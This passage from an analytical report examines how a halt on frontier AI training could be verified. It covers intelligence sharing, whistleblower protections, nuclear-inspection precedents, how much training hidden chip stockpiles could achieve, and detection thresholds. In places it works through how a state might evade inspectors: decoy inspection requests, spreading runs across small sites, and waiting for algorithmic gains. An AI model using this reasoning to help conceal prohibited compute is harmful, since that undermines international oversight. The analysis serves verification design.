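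The intelligence convinced the board but did not get inspectors into the sites. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The discovery of Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had a better immediate outcome. American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched a tunnel complex at a military base near Qom for several years before telling the IAEA about it in September 2009. Iran had declared the site a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the site had been discovered. Inspectors entered in October and found an unfinished plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Fordow shows that intelligence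 agencies can find a buried military site before it starts operating, although other governments didn't learn of it for years.

An agency may delay because revealing its evidence could expose its source. A photograph can show how good a satellite's camera is, and a ministry might be able to identify an informant from an accurate chip count. The agency's government could keep watching the cluster in secret, but then it could not use what it knew to persuade anyone else. If it accused another state without showing evidence, that state could call the accusation a lie. The IAEA faced this difficulty when governments gave it documents about suspected nuclear weapons research in Iran but did not let it give Iran copies of many of them. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries.

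The draft treaty may make this problem worse. Article X requires the technical body to protect confidential information, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Read literally, this would send an American tip about a hidden Chinese cluster to the Chinese government, so the United States would probably give the body very little. Negotiators could fix this by letting the state that supplies information decide who may see it, a rule Scher and colleagues describe as common in intelligence-sharing agreements.

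A government could also request an inspection of a site without explaining how it found the site, or use commercial satellite images as public evidence. It could disguise which site its informant had named by including innocent ones in its requests, though each decoy would use up one of the 20 annual visits. Smaller countries would still have to decide whether to believe the accuser. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could rely on the United States and China to check each other, but both governments would also have reasons to exaggerate.

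### Soldiers and engineers who might talk

An informant can report a cluster of any size, including one in storage, so informants could reveal clusters that satellites miss. A large project also has many potential informants. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many builders, maintenance workers and suppliers.

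If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.*

If 500 people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 0.5% chance of blowing the whistle, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. That falls to about 4% for 40 vetted officers with a 0.1% chance each. The individual chances are invented, and people who work together don't make such decisions independently, but the example illustrates how much weaker whistleblowing could be in a small, vetted unit.

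Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors and public officials who report violations, along with their families. Members would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and secrecy contracts could not prevent them from reporting. Soldiers would also need protection from state secrets laws. Under China's criminal law, passing state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. American officials can go to prison for giving classified information to unauthorised people. Both countries would have to exempt reports to the technical body, and officers would have to trust the exemption enough to risk prison or, in China, possibly death.

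Insiders also need to know what counts as a violation. An engineer might know that a bunker contains 8,000 chips but not whether the ministry has declared them. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. A defence ministry could show staff only the entry for their own site, so they could report a missing or false entry without learning about other bases.

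Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, shows how much a senior defector can reveal. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in August 1995, four years after UN inspectors began work in Iraq. Within weeks, Iraq admitted filling weapons with biological agents and gave the inspectors a large collection of documents.

But asylum can also reward informants who lie. An Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in his case against Iraq at the UN Security Council in February 2003. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had lied. Inspectors would need to check an informant's story against chip records or satellite images before accusing anyone, and such checks would be hardest for chips in storage.

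Inspectors can interview people who have not come forward, but the host government can influence those interviews. Before the 2003 invasion, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and take them abroad with their families. Many scientists still refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. Scher and colleagues' draft allows the home state to oversee interviews with AI researchers to prevent misconduct, and this oversight could intimidate military researchers in the same way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that better lie detection would make interviews more credible. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

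Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering work, so fewer people would know about a secret project. Even then, a military cluster would probably need people to build the hall, repair the cooling and replace broken servers. Inspectors might learn more from an electrician than from the researchers, especially if the electrician had worked at several bases and noticed that one needed far more power than the others.

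## What an uncounted stockpile could do during a halt

Some hidden clusters will probably escape even a thorough search. How dangerous they are depends on how much training their owners can finish before someone finds the clusters or the halt ends. A few hundred missing chips would be enough to exceed the strictest proposed limit, while exceeding the loosest would take hundreds of thousands of chips or many years.

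### From missing chips to training runs

The computation in a secret training run, as in a legal one, equals the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, running time and utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve). At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Dividing a proposed limit by this figure gives the number of H100s a secret project would need to reach it in 100 days.

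Koopmanschap and Barten collected the training limits from four proposed agreements, and the highest is 1,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷. None of the four uses 10²⁶, but it is useful for comparison. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

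| Limit (FLOP) | Who proposes it | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time 200,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 1.4 days |
| 10²⁶ | None of the four | 29,000 | 14 days |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 145 days |

An accounting error of 200,000 chips would be about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. In 100 days, those chips could complete about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far above the two lower limits but below 10²⁷. They would pass 10²⁷ after another six and a half weeks. An error of this size could therefore hide a violation of any of the four proposals if a halt lasted longer than five months.

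The 5,000 unexplained chips in the running example are a much smaller problem. They could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁵ in about two months, but would need 16 years to reach 10²⁷. They would therefore be alarming under Scher and colleagues' limit but close to harmless under Aguirre's.

Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be enough in about six weeks. But those chips are presumably spread among many buyers, and the army would have to gather them, link them and find the electricity to run them.

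Cost is a more serious obstacle at the higher limits. Berg and Ho used a price equivalent to about $45,000 per H100. At that price, 290 chips cost $13 million and 290,000 cost $13 billion. A defence ministry could easily hide $13 million in its budget, but a rival would have a reasonable chance of noticing $13 billion.

The chip numbers in the table depend on the assumed arithmetic precision and utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run faster 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which would cut the 290 chips to about 116. A hidden cluster built from several chip models with poor links between them might manage only 20% utilisation, which would double the 290 to 580. Spreading a run over many small sites would probably lower utilisation too, but it could make each site harder to find.

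### What a banned run would produce

Breaking the limit does not necessarily produce a dangerous model. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. An army that secretly trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would have used a twentieth of that, and the model might be worse than those the army could legally run throughout the halt. The low limit is still useful because it leaves a margin for better training methods.

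A secret project would usually do better to improve an existing model. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this kind of further training, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days. Dean (2025), whose *Compute Forecast* also uses H100-equivalents, points out that they are a good guide to how well chips can run models as well as train them. The army could therefore use a hidden stockpile to run many instances of a model it had copied before the halt and set them to work on AI research.

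Two of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ for Aguirre, roughly the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit. If inspectors found 200,000 linked H100s in a tunnel, they could show a violation of either speed limit without evidence of any training.

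### Using time in place of chips

A state with few hidden chips can compensate by running them for longer. Over three years, 10,000 H100s could complete about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run that 100,000 could finish in 150 days. A cluster of 10,000 is about the smallest that commercial satellites can reliably find when nobody is hiding it.

Hardware failures would slow the project too little for rivals to rely on them. Even at a high failure rate of 6% a year, an army that could not replace its chips would lose about 9% of the work over three years and 25% over ten.

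Another disadvantage of a long run is that its engineers commit most of their computing to methods they chose at the start. If much better methods appear in the second year, they have to adapt a half-trained model or begin again. A patient project might instead spend two years on small experiments and start its main run in the third.

### How better algorithms shrink the number of chips

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently, which is called algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress triples training efficiency every year, a model that needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days at the start of a halt could be trained in the same time two years later with about 32,000, a ninth as many.

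*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the gain at about 3.5-fold a year. It compares the time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) of models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families. The estimate is consistent with Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

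The uncertainty grows quickly over a long halt. The table starts with a model that needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after two years | H100s needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 88,000 | 15,000 |
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 1,200 |
| 3.5-fold | 24,000 | 550 |
| 5.3-fold | 10,000 | 70 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the project with 10,000 chips would gain by waiting until the third year to start its main run. That run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only a third of the three-year total, but with algorithms nine times as efficient. The result would be equivalent to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original algorithms, almost three times as much as training continuously from the start.

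All these rates come from years when companies were buying more chips and publishing at least some of their methods. A halt could slow progress by reducing the number of large experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. In that model, halving the growth in compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

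Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. He catalogued 36 improvements used in training two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power was needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s, half as many as in the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues would register. The study covers only methods that developers had already found. The next improvements may need larger experiments, and a method tested on a small model might not work on a large one.

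A commenter in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small secret project would gain less from new methods than the table suggests. The commenter gave no support for the figure, so it is safer to treat a small project's likely gains as unknown.

States could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but each reduction would leave more hidden clusters large enough to exceed it. They could also restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such restrictions would slow algorithmic progress.

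### How long a secret project might take

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed public forecast of a secret project during an international slowdown. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, in 2029. Without it, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030 and reached superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, at about the same time or a year later. The group recommends the deal and says that the events that follow from it in the scenario are a prediction.

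In one branch, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development, so the secret project has about one chip for every 200 used that way. A reader calculated from the branch that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044.

Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate as "somewhere north of a decade", but applies it to the 1.5% of chips that the planners do not expect to find. That would be 3 million H100-equivalents, six times the number in the branch. It is hard to see why six times as much computing power would make so little difference, so the two accounts may describe separate calculations.

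The forecast depends mainly on the assumption that computing power drives AI progress, so a project with few chips moves slowly even if its researchers are excellent. The group also assumes that the project gets few useful algorithms from outside and starts far enough from superintelligence to have a lot of work left. The estimate would also have to change if the project could buy more chips during the deal.

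The group's rule of thumb, that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, allows a rough check. Suppose a leading company with 20 million H100-equivalents would need one year to finish the work. This figure is invented, but is a tenth of the scenario's world stock. If the rule also holds for much smaller projects, the time needed is

*secret project's time = company's time × 5^log₁₀(company's chips ÷ secret project's chips).*

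A project with 500,000 chips would then take about 13 years, which fits the 2044 date. With 1.5 million chips, the group's median estimate before allowing for detection, it would take about six years, and with 3 million about four. A decade is plausible for the stockpile in the branch, but the margin would be much smaller if China hid as many chips as the group thinks possible.

### Objections to the ten-year estimate

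The reader who worked out the 2044 date asked why the secret project should need more than ten years. If the halt took full effect in early 2030 and racing companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence in 2031, only about a year's work was left. The reader also doubted that the project would have to start with weaker models than those available to the public, and thought China would insist on being allowed to catch up with the United States before accepting any freeze.

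An author replied that a year's work for companies with enormous clusters could take a much smaller project far longer. The rule of thumb is consistent with this, but the time needed depends heavily on when the halt begins. If the leading company were only three months from superintelligence, the project with 500,000 chips would need about three years instead of 13. In another exchange, the group accepted that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated coding. It prefers a start at least a year before that point.

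A secret project could also move faster by reading the AI research that Plan A requires companies to publish so that governments and the public can judge its risks. It could copy a new algorithm from a published paper, though it could not copy a data centre. The author said this risk is one of the main reasons the plan lets the legal stock of chips grow while holding back algorithms.

Another reader doubted that a secret project would need published algorithms, and asked what would stop it from rediscovering the banned ones. The reader assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. On that assumption, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains' worth of computation, and might be very dangerous if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. But this is not evidence that anyone is close to finding one, and estimates of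 the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement went further, arguing that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter thought limits on large clusters could buy time but would not be enough without restrictions on publishing research. The planners replied that Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to assess risks.

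The commenter wanted Chinese and American researchers to be present in each other's laboratories so that both governments would learn of any breakthrough. Another participant pointed out that each government could then run the new algorithm on hidden chips without telling the other, even if the two kept the method secret from everyone else.

The group expects to be very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, thanks to lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI work confidentially. The author thought other governments would very likely detect a project of this size even without those tools, but was less sure of this. So the tools would have to be ready before the project finished, and each objection is a reason to think it might finish early.

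Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, suggests studying a version of the deal that mainly limits computing power and restricts algorithms less. He thinks this version would be easier to enforce. It would also be closer to a training halt that caps the stock of chips, but a secret project would probably have better algorithms than under the original deal.

### When a secret lead would matter

A secret project's advantage also depends on how advanced everyone else's AI is. One participant in the discussions of Plan A argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic benefit if legal AI kept improving, but might bring a large one if states had dismantled the chip industry. A training halt could have a similar effect. If every legal model stayed at its 2027 level, an army that secretly trained a model two years more advanced would have AI that nobody else could match.

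Another reader replied that a better model does not immediately win a war. The army would still need factories, robots and weapons, and rivals would probably see it building them. In a world full of AI data centres and robots, as in Plan A, the same build-up would attract less attention. This reply is less reassuring if the model is used mainly for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis, which need no new factories.

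Rivals that discovered the project could also leave the halt and use their counted chips. Even a hidden stockpile of 200,000 H100-equivalents is small beside the millions that American companies own. The secret project would therefore have the greatest advantage if it finished before anyone noticed, or if its rivals had destroyed most of their own chips.

### How much cheating a halt must detect

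Koopmanschap and Barten say the search for hidden capacity succeeds only if no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Under the 10²⁴ limit, inspectors would have to be confident that no state could run about 290 hidden H100s for 100 days, or about 80 for a year. Neither satellites nor a ledger with an ordinary error of a few thousand chips can provide that confidence.

American arms-control officials have used a less demanding standard. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. A treaty could pass this test even if inspectors might miss a few forbidden missiles, as long as those missiles would not change the outcome of a war.

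Nuclear inspectors work with both a quantity and a deadline. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms within about a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb within weeks. A training halt could set a similar quantity for chips:

*significant stockpile = dangerous training compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time to detect and respond).*

If the dangerous amount is 10²⁷ FLOP and rivals need a year to detect and stop a project, a stockpile of about 80,000 H100s is significant. If they need two years, the number falls to 40,000. If efficiency triples each year, 80,000 falls to about 9,000 after two years, even if rivals can still respond within a year. Search methods that were good enough at the start of the halt could therefore become too weak later.

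The main difficulty is deciding how much uncounted compute would be dangerous. Military planners could estimate what an extra 100 missiles would do, but nobody knows how much compute would give an army a decisive advantage, or how sudden that advantage would be. A government that wanted to avoid a crisis could therefore always claim that a violation was too small to matter. A strict limit weakens this excuse, because inspectors only have to show that a state crossed it.

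Small violations can add up. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker told the Senate that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Under a training halt, a few thousand chips missing each year could become a significant stockpile after several years, and the early shortfalls might be the only warning.

Governments would have much less time to respond than they had in some older disputes. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, at a location the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which was still unfinished after six years of argument. By contrast, 200,000 hidden H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in five months.

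An agreement could set one threshold for investigating missing chips and a higher one for requiring the state to produce them. Some proposed limits on training also have two thresholds. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would both require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷, while Scher et al. would monitor training from 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴. For chips, 5,000 missing might lead to questions and a search of the records, while 80,000 missing would require the state to produce them by a deadline or face an agreed penalty.
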